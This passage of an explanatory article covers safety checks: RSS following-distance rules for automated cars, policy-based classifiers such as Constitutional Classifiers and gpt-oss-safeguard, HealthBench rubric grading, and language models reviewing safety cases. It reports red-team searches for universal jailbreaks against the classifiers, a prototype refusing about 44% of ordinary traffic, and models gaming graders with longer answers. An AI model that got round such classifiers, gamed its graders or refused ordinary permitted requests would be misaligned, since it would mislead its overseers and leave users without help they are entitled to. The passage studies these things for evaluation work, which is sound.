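- *b*<sub>min</sub> is the least it will brake afterwards;
- *b*<sub>max</sub> is the hardest the front car will brake.

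Suppose the front car suddenly brakes at *b*<sub>max</sub>. In the worst case, the rear car is just starting to accelerate. It covers *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² before it responds, by which time its speed is *v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *b* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so the rear car covers another (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>). Meanwhile, the front car travels *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>). The gap has to make up the difference:

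*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

If this is negative, *d* is zero. This happens when the front car is pulling away fast enough that any gap will do.

If there is room for both cars at the end, they also do not touch before they stop. The front car brakes harder than the rear one, so after their speeds become equal, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers the end.

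Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> = 4 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 12.5 + 0.4 m before it responds and another 87.8 m while braking. The front car travels 39.1 m while braking. The minimum distance is therefore about 62 m, or two and a half seconds of driving at 25 m/s. The table shows how this distance changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

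| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 62 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 32 m |
| Response time of 0.8 s | 76 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s² | 38 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 101 m |
| Wet road that halves both braking figures | 110 m |

The mechanics behind the formula are uncontroversial, but the safe distance it gives can vary by a factor of more than three depending on the parameters. Deciding what counts as reasonable care is now almost entirely a matter of choosing those parameters.

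An automated car can compare its actual gap with *d* at every moment. When the gap becomes too small, RSS prescribes a "proper response". The car may accelerate by up to *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b*<sub>min</sub> until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still unsafe, it mustn't start moving. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves that no collisions occur in this case, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

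The check works out a limit on acceleration for each nearby car separately and applies the strictest one, so it doesn't have to predict what everyone on the road will do next. To keep these limits from conflicting, the rules don't require the front car to speed up when someone approaches too fast from behind. Such a requirement could force it to accelerate for one car and brake for another at the same time.

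### Who decides what is reasonable?

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, and accepted that the values could differ for robotic and human drivers, and for wet or icy roads. If *b*<sub>max</sub> is too low, the front car may brake harder than the formula allows for, and the proof no longer applies. If it is very high, the automated car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, and traffic can't flow normally.

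IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions a developer's safety model has to make about other road users in a set of common driving situations, such as how fast they might be going, how hard they might brake and how long they might take to respond. These assumptions should cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour. But the standard does not set the numbers, so of two developers who both follow it, one could choose 32 m and the other 62 m in the example above.

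Another option is to estimate the values from how people drive. *SafeCast* (2025), which presents a system for predicting the movements of nearby vehicles, uses a response time of 0.8 s on highways and infers limits on braking and acceleration from recorded trajectories. One aim was to make the system less conservative than fixed values would.

A developer who used the same approach to set *b*<sub>max</sub> for a safety check could set it too low. Drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so recordings of ordinary traffic may contain few examples of emergency braking. If the hardest braking in the data were 5 m/s², the formula would give a distance of 38 m, but a front car braking at 8 m/s² would require 62 m. Recordings show what drivers usually do, and somebody still has to decide how unusual an event the car should be ready for. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the related point that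 the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

### Objections to RSS

One complaint about RSS is that it assigns blame for crashes without necessarily preventing them. Its inventors largely accept this, since a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it and could only rule that out by staying parked. They add that an automated car should make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, and that there would be no accidents if everyone followed the rules. But *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), which uses RSS to assign responsibility in simulated crashes, calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to comply perfectly. A car could therefore follow RSS perfectly and still crash more often than a very defensive human driver, so we still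 need to measure how often it crashes, even if we can prove that it follows the rules.

RSS also relies on accurate measurements. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that the car needs to know the state of both vehicles, the shape of the road and the driving conditions, and that uncertainty about these complicates any proof of safety. In the example, if the sensors measure the front car's speed as 25 m/s when it is 22 m/s, the calculated distance is about 9 m too short. A change in conditions can also make a situation unsafe even though both cars have followed the rules. If the rear car reaches a patch of ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs about 149 m.

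Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues deal with sensing separately. They propose at least two independent systems for detecting each object, which engineers can test offline against recorded data. They think that roughly 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to reach one fatality per billion hours. If failures are independent, two systems that each fail in one hour out of 30,000 would fail together in roughly one hour out of a billion. However, heavy fog or a low sun could affect both at once, and joint failures would then be much more common.

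The third objection is that cautious values disrupt traffic. On a busy road, other drivers tend to move into a 62 m gap, and the automated car then has to drop back to restore it. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues made usefulness one of their goals for this reason. For example, they rejected a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust, because it would block traffic in most places. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up that extends RSS to driver assistance, also warns against overly defensive driving. Part of their answer is that automated cars can safely follow more closely than people because they can respond faster and brake more effectively. This reduces the distance in the table from 62 m to 32 m, but only if the brakes and tyres can deliver 6 m/s² on the road at the time.

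A distance rule also doesn't measure whether a car is making progress, since a parked car never breaks it. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in steel rolling. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, they proved key safety properties for all 174 of their control programs, but the best one stalled in unfamiliar conditions.

### Ranking the rules

Adding a rule that the car must make progress creates conflicts. Suppose a broken-down van blocks most of a lane, with a solid line on one side and a cyclist waiting on the other. The car has three possible plans:

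| Plan | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | make progress |
| Cross the solid line | stay in lane |
| Squeeze past the cyclist | leave 1.5 m of space for cyclists |

If all the rules are absolute, every plan fails and the check can't help the planner choose. One solution is to rank the rules, so that the planner compares plans on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. If space for cyclists comes first, staying in lane second and progress third, the car waits behind the van, possibly for hours. If progress ranks above staying in lane, the car crosses the line when the way is clear. It never squeezes past the cyclist under either ranking, because space for cyclists comes first in both.

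The repair to the autopilot's requirements was a small ranking of this kind because it put the pilot's control ahead of the return to the normal state. RSS also includes a ranking, since its fifth rule requires a car to avoid an accident only if it can do so without causing another.

A strict ranking can also produce odd results. If the car could pass the cyclist leaving a gap of 1.49 m, it would still wait, because no amount of delay can outweigh a tiny breach of a more important rule. Engineers can address this by choosing more numbers, either a tolerance so that a shortfall of a few centimetres doesn't count, or weights that let the planner trade some rules off against each other.

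## How are written policies and expert rubrics turned into checks on a model's answers?

Whether a chatbot's answer is safe depends on what the words mean, who is asking and what they might do next, rather than on quantities like speed or braking distance that can be put into a formula. Developers therefore usually write the safety criterion in ordinary language, as a policy or a rubric, and have a language model apply it.

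### From a policy document to a verdict

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions to the model, definitions of key terms, criteria for violating and allowed content, and four to six short borderline examples.

The guide includes a policy on dangerous activities for services that teenagers use. It defines "facilitation" as giving instructions, materials or preparation steps, and "glorification" as making an activity look exciting or admirable in a way that could encourage imitation. It then sorts content into categories, each with examples. Asking why viral challenges injure people is allowed, and so is a news report without enough detail to copy. Telling someone that everyone at school is doing the challenge is a violation, even though it contains no instructions. A news report can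 make a stunt look exciting, so the definitions alone might not settle whether it is allowed, and the example helps decide.

The policy also has to specify the output, which can be a single digit or a label with the rule number and a short reason. OpenAI recommends asking for a reason because the model then considers more of the policy. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and tells writers to state which rule takes priority when two conflict, much as engineers rank the rules for a car. Ambiguous cases should be escalated to a person.

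Some classifiers return a score, and the developer picks the score at which content fails. When a model returns only a label, the wording of the policy sets the threshold. For example, the teen policy covers activities that "could realistically cause" serious harm, and changing this to "are likely to cause" would let more content through.

Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400–600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although the model can handle about 10,000. Many policies for human moderators are far longer than 600 tokens, so someone has to decide which exceptions to leave out. OpenAI suggests first testing a draft on sample content, which can expose definitions that are too broad.

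### Training a classifier on synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic turned a policy, called a constitution, into a trained classifier. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and forbids helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

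Getting from this list to a working check takes several steps:

1. A model without safety training writes questions that cover all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model filters out any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Software produces more versions of each example, for instance by translating or paraphrasing it.
4. The team adds model-written attacks and a pool of harmless conversations from contractors.
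5. The team trains one language model to classify questions and another to classify answers.

The second classifier estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the answer stops there. To set the thresholds, Sharma and his colleagues first fixed limits on false alarms, then tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. On multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points.

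The main danger is a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round the safeguards for nearly every question in a field. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for one that worked on a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and sent in 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got all ten forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

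But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a check that refuses that much is much easier to make robust. A later version, which used the chemical weapons constitution, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It used 23.7% more computing power and blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. People hadn't attacked this version, though, so the best evidence of robustness and the low refusal rate came from different systems.

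Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured both on one system. Their classifier reads each answer together with the question, and most traffic gets only a very cheap first check, called a linear probe. While Claude writes, it computes a long list of internal numbers, *h*, for each token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights *w* and turns the total into a probability of harm:

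*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *b* is a constant and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Claude already computes *h*, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and his colleagues estimated that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the conversation, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they only trigger this second check.

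| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Traffic refused | High-risk findings | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

An attack counts as a high-risk finding if it gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody got the final system to answer all eight in that much detail in about 1,736 hours.

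The new system needs far less computation, but its other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the last generation already refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The gain in robustness could be due to chance. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions, payments and protected models also differed between rounds.

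Even when a system refuses few conversations, most of its refusals can be wrong. Suppose 10 in a million conversations are dangerous and the system refuses all 10. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it refuses 500 per million, and 490 of those are false alarms.

### Giving the policy to the model each time

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a policy as input and reasons in writing before it gives a label. An ordinary classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer the rules from labelled examples. Gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts.

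Safety Reasoner can apply a new policy as soon as someone edits the text. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. However, safety reasoning uses a lot of computing, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches. OpenAI therefore also uses small classifiers to first pick out content on subjects such as biology or self-harm for Safety Reasoner to examine.

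OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores on an internal test of 46.3% for the larger model, 43.6% for the smaller one and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The test gives the model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if every label is right, so accurate labelling of individual policies can still produce a low score. With ten policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each, with independent errors, would score about 48%.

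On two public collections, the larger model's F1 scores were 82.9% and 79.3%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of violating content that the check catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score doesn't reveal whether the errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses, which matters a great deal for a safety check.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | gpt-oss-safeguard |
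|---|---|---|
| Where the policy enters | when a model writes the training examples | when the check runs |
| After a change of policy | generate new examples and retrain | edit the text |
| Speed and cost | cheap enough to screen all traffic | slow, so best kept for preselected content |
| Visible reasons | a score only | written reasoning |

The published figures don't show which design is more accurate because the companies tested them on different content. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for complex risks. A model that reads the policy each time makes more sense when the rules change often or there are few training examples. Its written reasoning helps reviewers find mistakes, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy,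 so reviewers still have to check it against the text.

### How doctors' rubrics work in HealthBench

A model's answer to a medical question can comply with every policy and still omit something the patient needed to know. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to test for such omissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries and 26 specialties took part. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to find weaknesses in the models.

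Doctors write criteria for a particular conversation and assign each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum it could have earned.

In an invented example, a user writes that her father has had a fever and a stiff neck since this morning, and asks what he can take. The model's answer includes a safe dose of paracetamol, a note that these symptoms can mean meningitis, and a suggestion to see a doctor tomorrow if he is no better.

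| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | +10 | no |
| Explains that the symptoms can mean meningitis | +6 | yes |
| Asks about confusion, a rash or sensitivity to light | +4 | no |
| Gives a safe dose of paracetamol | +3 | yes |
| Uses plain language | +2 | yes |
| Suggests waiting until tomorrow | −9 | yes |

The answer earns 6 + 3 + 2 − 9 = 2 points out of 25, or 8%. A reply that only told her, in plain words, to call an ambulance would get 48%. The weights therefore put the safe answer well ahead of the more informative but dangerous one. But this gap depends on the grader noticing the one sentence that advises her to wait. If the grader missed it, the dangerous answer would score 44%.

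HealthBench averages scores over thousands of conversations. This average is reasonable for comparing models but would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release one, because a model could score well on average and still fail nearly every emergency. A release check would need a separate threshold for the most important criteria.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench rubrics to the AI summaries in Google's search results. The rubrics for 3,474 summaries contained 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. Most criteria were specific to one conversation, and the rest were "consensus" criteria shared between conversations.

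### Does the grader agree with the doctors?

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its verdicts with those of doctors on the 34 consensus criteria. The doctors gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 answers. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other.

The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in OpenAI's test and 0.707 when *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated it on a sample of 3,000 rows. The result is reproducible, but it is hard to tell from the score how good the grader is. The check in the earlier table of 100 items missed half of the dangerous items, yet its macro-F1 is 0.72, the average of 0.5 on the items it should flag and 0.94 on those it should pass. A grader that scores 0.71 could catch far more or far fewer dangerous items than that check, depending on which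 errors it makes.

Agreement with doctors also can't get very high if the doctors disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the identity of the doctor explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement did not arise mainly because some doctors were stricter than others. The particular criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases, and neither medical specialty nor the text features the researchers tried could account for it.

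The odds that the doctors would disagree were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. If they disagreed on 20% of clear cases, they would disagree on about 39% of unclear ones. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This suggests that people who write test cases could reduce some of the disagreement by including details such as the patient's age or current medication, although missing information accounted for only about 3% of the total variation.

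GPT-4.1 and o3, the newest models in OpenAI's original test, outscored the doctors' own answers in April 2025. OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as consulting on a patient's care, writing documents and medical research, according to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*. At least three doctors write and revise each rubric in three phases. OpenAI chose examples that its latest models found difficult, so scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable. The new benchmark also deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Training a model against a grader makes this kind of gaming more likely.

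### Testing the rubric as well as the grader

A grader can apply a rubric perfectly and still give the wrong result if the clinician who wrote it left something out. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) tests for this. A clinician compares three to five AI-written notes about the same consultation, picks the best and the worst, and then writes a rubric. An automated scorer applies the rubric three times. If the scores don't consistently place the clinician's best note above the worst, the rubric has failed to capture the clinician's judgement.

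This test is sensible because clinicians may find it easier to recognise a bad note than to list everything that makes it bad. But it is fairly easy to pass, because the best and worst notes are the easiest pair to tell apart and the clinician has already seen both when she writes the criteria. Ranking new notes about the same consultation would be a harder test.

Developers can grade answers with a general model or with one trained on doctors' verdicts. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, uses both. Its main grader, GPT-5.1, judges one criterion at a time, and if the software can't read the grader's reply, the criterion counts as "not met". A much smaller model, trained on doctors' labels, serves as a cross-check. The researchers wanted the main grader to be independent of the benchmark's own labels, so they preferred a model that hadn't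 been trained on them.

### Are model graders better at some kinds of harm?

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six models as graders, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The requests were 300 for advice or decisions in regulated areas such as credit and visas, and 56 involving violence, self-harm or crime. GPT-4o mini answered all of them, and each grader judged every answer on six yes-or-no questions, in English and five other languages.

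They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for more than two judges:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is how much the judges disagree, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is how much they would disagree if someone shuffled their labels at random. The table shows the results in English, with the raw percentage of matching verdicts in brackets.

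| Question | Regulated advice | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The graders gave matching verdicts 74% of the time on whether regulated advice was safe, which is no better than chance. Haiku rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other graders mostly accepted them.

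Individual graders could look consistent just by giving almost every answer the same verdict. When Command-A judged the safety of the same advice in different languages, its verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but its alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. Command-A called nearly everything safe, so shuffled labels would have disagreed only about 1.5% of the time, barely more than its actual disagreement of 1.3%.

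The researchers also read some of Gemini's verdicts in English and Hindi. Gemini was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it lacked. This matters for financial and medical advice, where a grader needs to catch missing warnings. In one case, Gemini marked a Hindi translation as unsafe because it had no warnings, but passed the English original, which had none either.

The contrast between violence and regulated advice calls for caution. GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violent requests or gave a standard disclaimer, and refusals are easy to recognise, so the graders may have been good at spotting refusals more than at judging harm. The study had no expert labels, so it can show whether the graders were consistent but not whether they were right. Stronger models released since then might do better.

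A panel of graders may not solve the problem. If six models voted on the regulated advice, the other five would usually outvote Haiku, but we can't conclude from the agreement figures that Haiku was wrong.

### Combining a few human ratings with many model ratings

The usual practice is to compare an automated grader with experts on a small sample, then rely on the grader alone if the two agree well enough. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, argues that this wastes the experts' ratings and suggests using them to correct the grader's average.

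Suppose a grader rates 1,000 answers and calls 92% of them safe. Experts rate a random 100 of those answers and call 84 safe, while the grader had called 91 safe. The grader overestimated the share of safe answers in this sample by 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 92 − 7 = 85%.

In general, let *X* be the grader's rating and *Y* the expert's, for *N* answers of which experts rate *n* at random. The estimate is

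average of *X* over all *N* answers + average of (*Y* − *X*) over the *n* answers

A bad grader makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the experts' sample is random. In the example, suppose the experts rejected eight answers that the grader had passed, and passed one that it had rejected. The margin of error is then about 6 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the experts' ratings alone. The 900 additional ratings bring only a modest gain, but they cost very little.

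Kim also works out how many human ratings a study needs. Let *n*\* be the number it would need without a grader, and *R*² the share of the variation in experts' ratings that the grader's ratings predict. Rearranging her formula gives

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1) / (1 − *R*²))

If *n*\* is 200 and *R*² is 0.7, a study with 2,000 model ratings needs 65 human ratings, and one with 400 model ratings needs about 92. The number of human ratings can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here, however many model ratings there are. If the grader doesn't predict the human ratings at all, the study still needs all 200.

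Expert review is more efficient when it concentrates on items where the grader is weak. In one of Kim's examples, the grader predicts expert ratings well for half of the items (*R*² = 0.8) and poorly for the other half (*R*² = 0.3). The most efficient design has experts rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Sampling both groups equally would take only slightly more, about 101.

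The method needs a pilot study to estimate *R*², and if the pilot overestimates it, the main study will be too small. The method also corrects only the average. A hospital could learn that about 85% of a chatbot's answers are safe, but not which ones, so it could use the method to audit the chatbot but not to approve individual answers.

### When the experts disagree

Kim's method, like nearly every other way of testing a check, treats the experts' ratings as the truth. But if three out of five doctors think an answer is safe, the reference label is usually just "safe". A grader that passes the answer is marked correct, and one that flags it is marked wrong, even though two doctors would have flagged it too. The final score doesn't show whether the doctors were split or all agreed.

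Training a classifier on majority verdicts makes this worse, because it learns the majority's view and treats the minority's concerns as noise. If the minority were the only two doctors who had worked in places without an ambulance service, for example, the check wouldn't reflect what they know. In HealthBench, doctors' identity had only a small effect, which suggests that camps that consistently disagreed weren't the main cause of disagreement there, but such camps could matter more for questions about values or culture.

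Synthetic data hide disagreement without resolving it. In Anthropic's method, an example's label depends on which part of the constitution the model wrote it for, so the classifier reflects the views of whoever wrote the constitution and the model's interpretation of it.

Choosing how to combine experts' verdicts is itself a safety decision. Suppose three experts judge independently, and each recognises 70% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones.

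| Flag the answer if | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| at least two experts flag it | 22% | 3% |
| any expert flags it | 3% | 27% |

Under the majority rule, 22% of the dangerous answers would enter the training data labelled as safe. Under the other rule, more than a quarter of the acceptable answers would enter it labelled as dangerous. (Real experts share training and blind spots, so their errors would overlap and extra opinions would help less.)

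Developers can avoid choosing between these rules by keeping every individual verdict, as HealthBench does when it scores the grader against each doctor's verdict separately. They can also train a classifier to predict how many experts would object to an answer, then pass answers that no expert would flag, block those that all would, and send the rest to a person.

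## Can software review a safety case?

The checks described so far each examine one thing, such as a source file, the gap between two cars or a chatbot's answer. Somebody still has to decide whether all the results together show that a system is safe enough to use. In industries such as aviation, rail and healthcare, developers make this argument in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (Many researchers say "assurance case", a broader term that also covers security and reliability.)

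The safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). The developer reviews the case first, and then a certification authority decides whether to accept it.

### A safety case for the thruster valve

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most common way to draw a safety case. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one, a solution points to a piece of evidence, and a context states where a claim applies. GSN gives each of these its own shape and joins them with arrows. Here is an invented case about the spacecraft thruster from the first section, set out as an outline instead of a diagram:

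```
G1  A computer fault can't keep a thruster firing for over 2 seconds
    C1  Applies to the flight software as launched
    S1  Argue over each safeguard that can close the valve
        G2  A timeout closes the valve after 2 seconds
            Sn1  Report on 200 tests of the timeout
        G3  A hardware watchdog restarts a hung computer
            and closes the valve
            (undeveloped)
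```

In GSN, "undeveloped" labels a claim that nobody has supported yet. A reviewer who checks only the form of this case will object to G3. A short program could find the same gap by following the arrows down from G1 and reporting any branch that ends without evidence. It could also report duplicate labels and loops in which a claim ends up supporting itself. Because the diagram is finite, the program always reaches an answer, unlike a tool that has to predict what software will do.

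If the engineers then delete G3, the diagram shows support for every remaining claim, and the argument has no flaws in form. But the timeout runs on the same computer whose faults G1 is about, and all 200 tests took place while that computer was working. The tests therefore support G2 but barely support G1. Clementine's thruster timeout had this flaw, and a reviewer could spot it only by knowing where the timeout runs, which the diagram doesn't show.

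The GSN standard divides a review into four stages of increasing difficulty. Reviewers first identify the claims, the evidence and the links between them. They then look for structural errors, check that each statement is complete and unambiguous, and finally ask whether the premises are convincing enough to support the conclusion. Yu and his colleagues warn that in a very long case the first stage can take so much work that reviewers judge the presentation and never assess the argument.

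Translating a safety case's claims into logic could let software check more of their substance. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) used Google's Gemini Pro to reduce 285 real claims to a subject, a verb and an object. The model kept the meaning of about 87% of them and altered or lost it in the other 36. For example, it shortened "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities". Bloomfield also had the model translate its logic back into English for people to compare with the original. This exposed many losses, but he warned that it can hide a mistake in the first translation. If the model writes that a threat assessment "is adequate" when the original only mentioned the assessment, the translation back into English will repeat the error.

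### Language models as reviewers

Yu and his colleagues wrote the four stages of review as rules and had language models apply them. For the first stage, the prompt tells the model to determine whether the evidence for each element relates to it and satisfies it, and whether each element contributes to the main goal. The model must report every problem in three parts:

```
Issue(E, D)
Description(I(n), E, ID)
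Suggest(I(n), E, Sg)
```

*E* is the element's label and *D* is its text. *I(n)* is the issue's number, *ID* is its explanation and *Sg* is the suggested repair. The model DeepSeek-R1 flagged G3 in the safety case for a pump that delivers painkillers. G3 is the claim that the pump's design mitigates overinfusion. The model's explanation was that the claim had no evidence, and its suggested repair was to add test results or a hazard analysis.

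The researchers call these rules predicates, a term from logic, but no software evaluates them the way a model checker evaluates FRET's formulas. The rules specify how to report a problem, but the language model still has to decide what counts as satisfying a claim.

The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They reviewed four published cases, and a fifth served as a worked example in some prompts. The five covered the infusion pump, an instant messaging server and three systems for cars. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, this produced 960 reviews. Two of the researchers agreed on guidelines, and one of them then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three qualities. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. These are its average ratings when the prompt included the rules and the example:

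| Stage of review | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the argument | 1.3 | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Structural errors | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Complete and unambiguous statements | 1.25 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Criticism of the argument | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3.0 |

The reviews were detailed and mostly accurate, but only moderately useful on anything but structure. The prompt made a large difference. The four models' scores, averaged over all three qualities, ranged from 2.9 to 3.6 with a bare description of the task, and from about 1.9 to 2.5 with the rules and the example.

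Even on structure, the models made mistakes that a simple program wouldn't. The pump's safety case used the label G3 twice, for overinfusion and for underinfusion. Gemini reported that both claims lacked evidence, although the underinfusion claim had plenty. GPT-4.1 found all five duplicated labels in one run, but the models reliably found only about half of the duplicates, and they overlooked some undeveloped claims. Ordinary software is better suited to these structural checks.

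In the harder stages, the models saw the text of each case but none of the documents it cited, and they often flagged those documents as vague. An engineer who had read the documents would find these comments useless. Leaving the documents out also meant that the study barely tested whether a model can judge substance, because nobody can tell whether a test report supports a claim without reading the report.

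The models also scored the safety cases themselves from 1 to 5. On individual cases, they agreed about as often as they would by chance, even though their average scores were all between 2.5 and 3.75. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A certification authority couldn't sensibly set a pass mark on such scores. We also don't know how many real flaws the models missed, because there were no expert reviews to compare them with.

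### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. "The timeout runs on the computer that has failed" is a defeater for the thruster case. In eliminative argumentation, engineers write these doubts into the case and gain confidence by answering them one at a time. Any they can't answer stay in the case as remaining risks.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) was an early test of whether a language model could find defeaters. It gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked it to list every defeater it could. The test used 61 claims about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, for which analysts had recorded 103 defeaters, and six claims about a drone's battery, with 20 defeaters. The model fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly matched over a third. It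 missed 17 of the 123, or 14%.

In many of its misses, the model accepted a claim's assumption and looked for problems elsewhere. For example, one claim about the collider relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might fool the system, but the model didn't question it. The model did suggest five plausible doubts about the drone that the analysts had left out, including bird attacks, which do happen.

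The 14% is a miss rate. Gohar and Lutz don't report how many of the model's suggestions were worthless, though they mention redundant and far-fetched ones, such as defeaters about budget constraints. A model that lists enough doubts will eventually match most of an analyst's list, so the miss rate alone is weak evidence of how much work the model saves.

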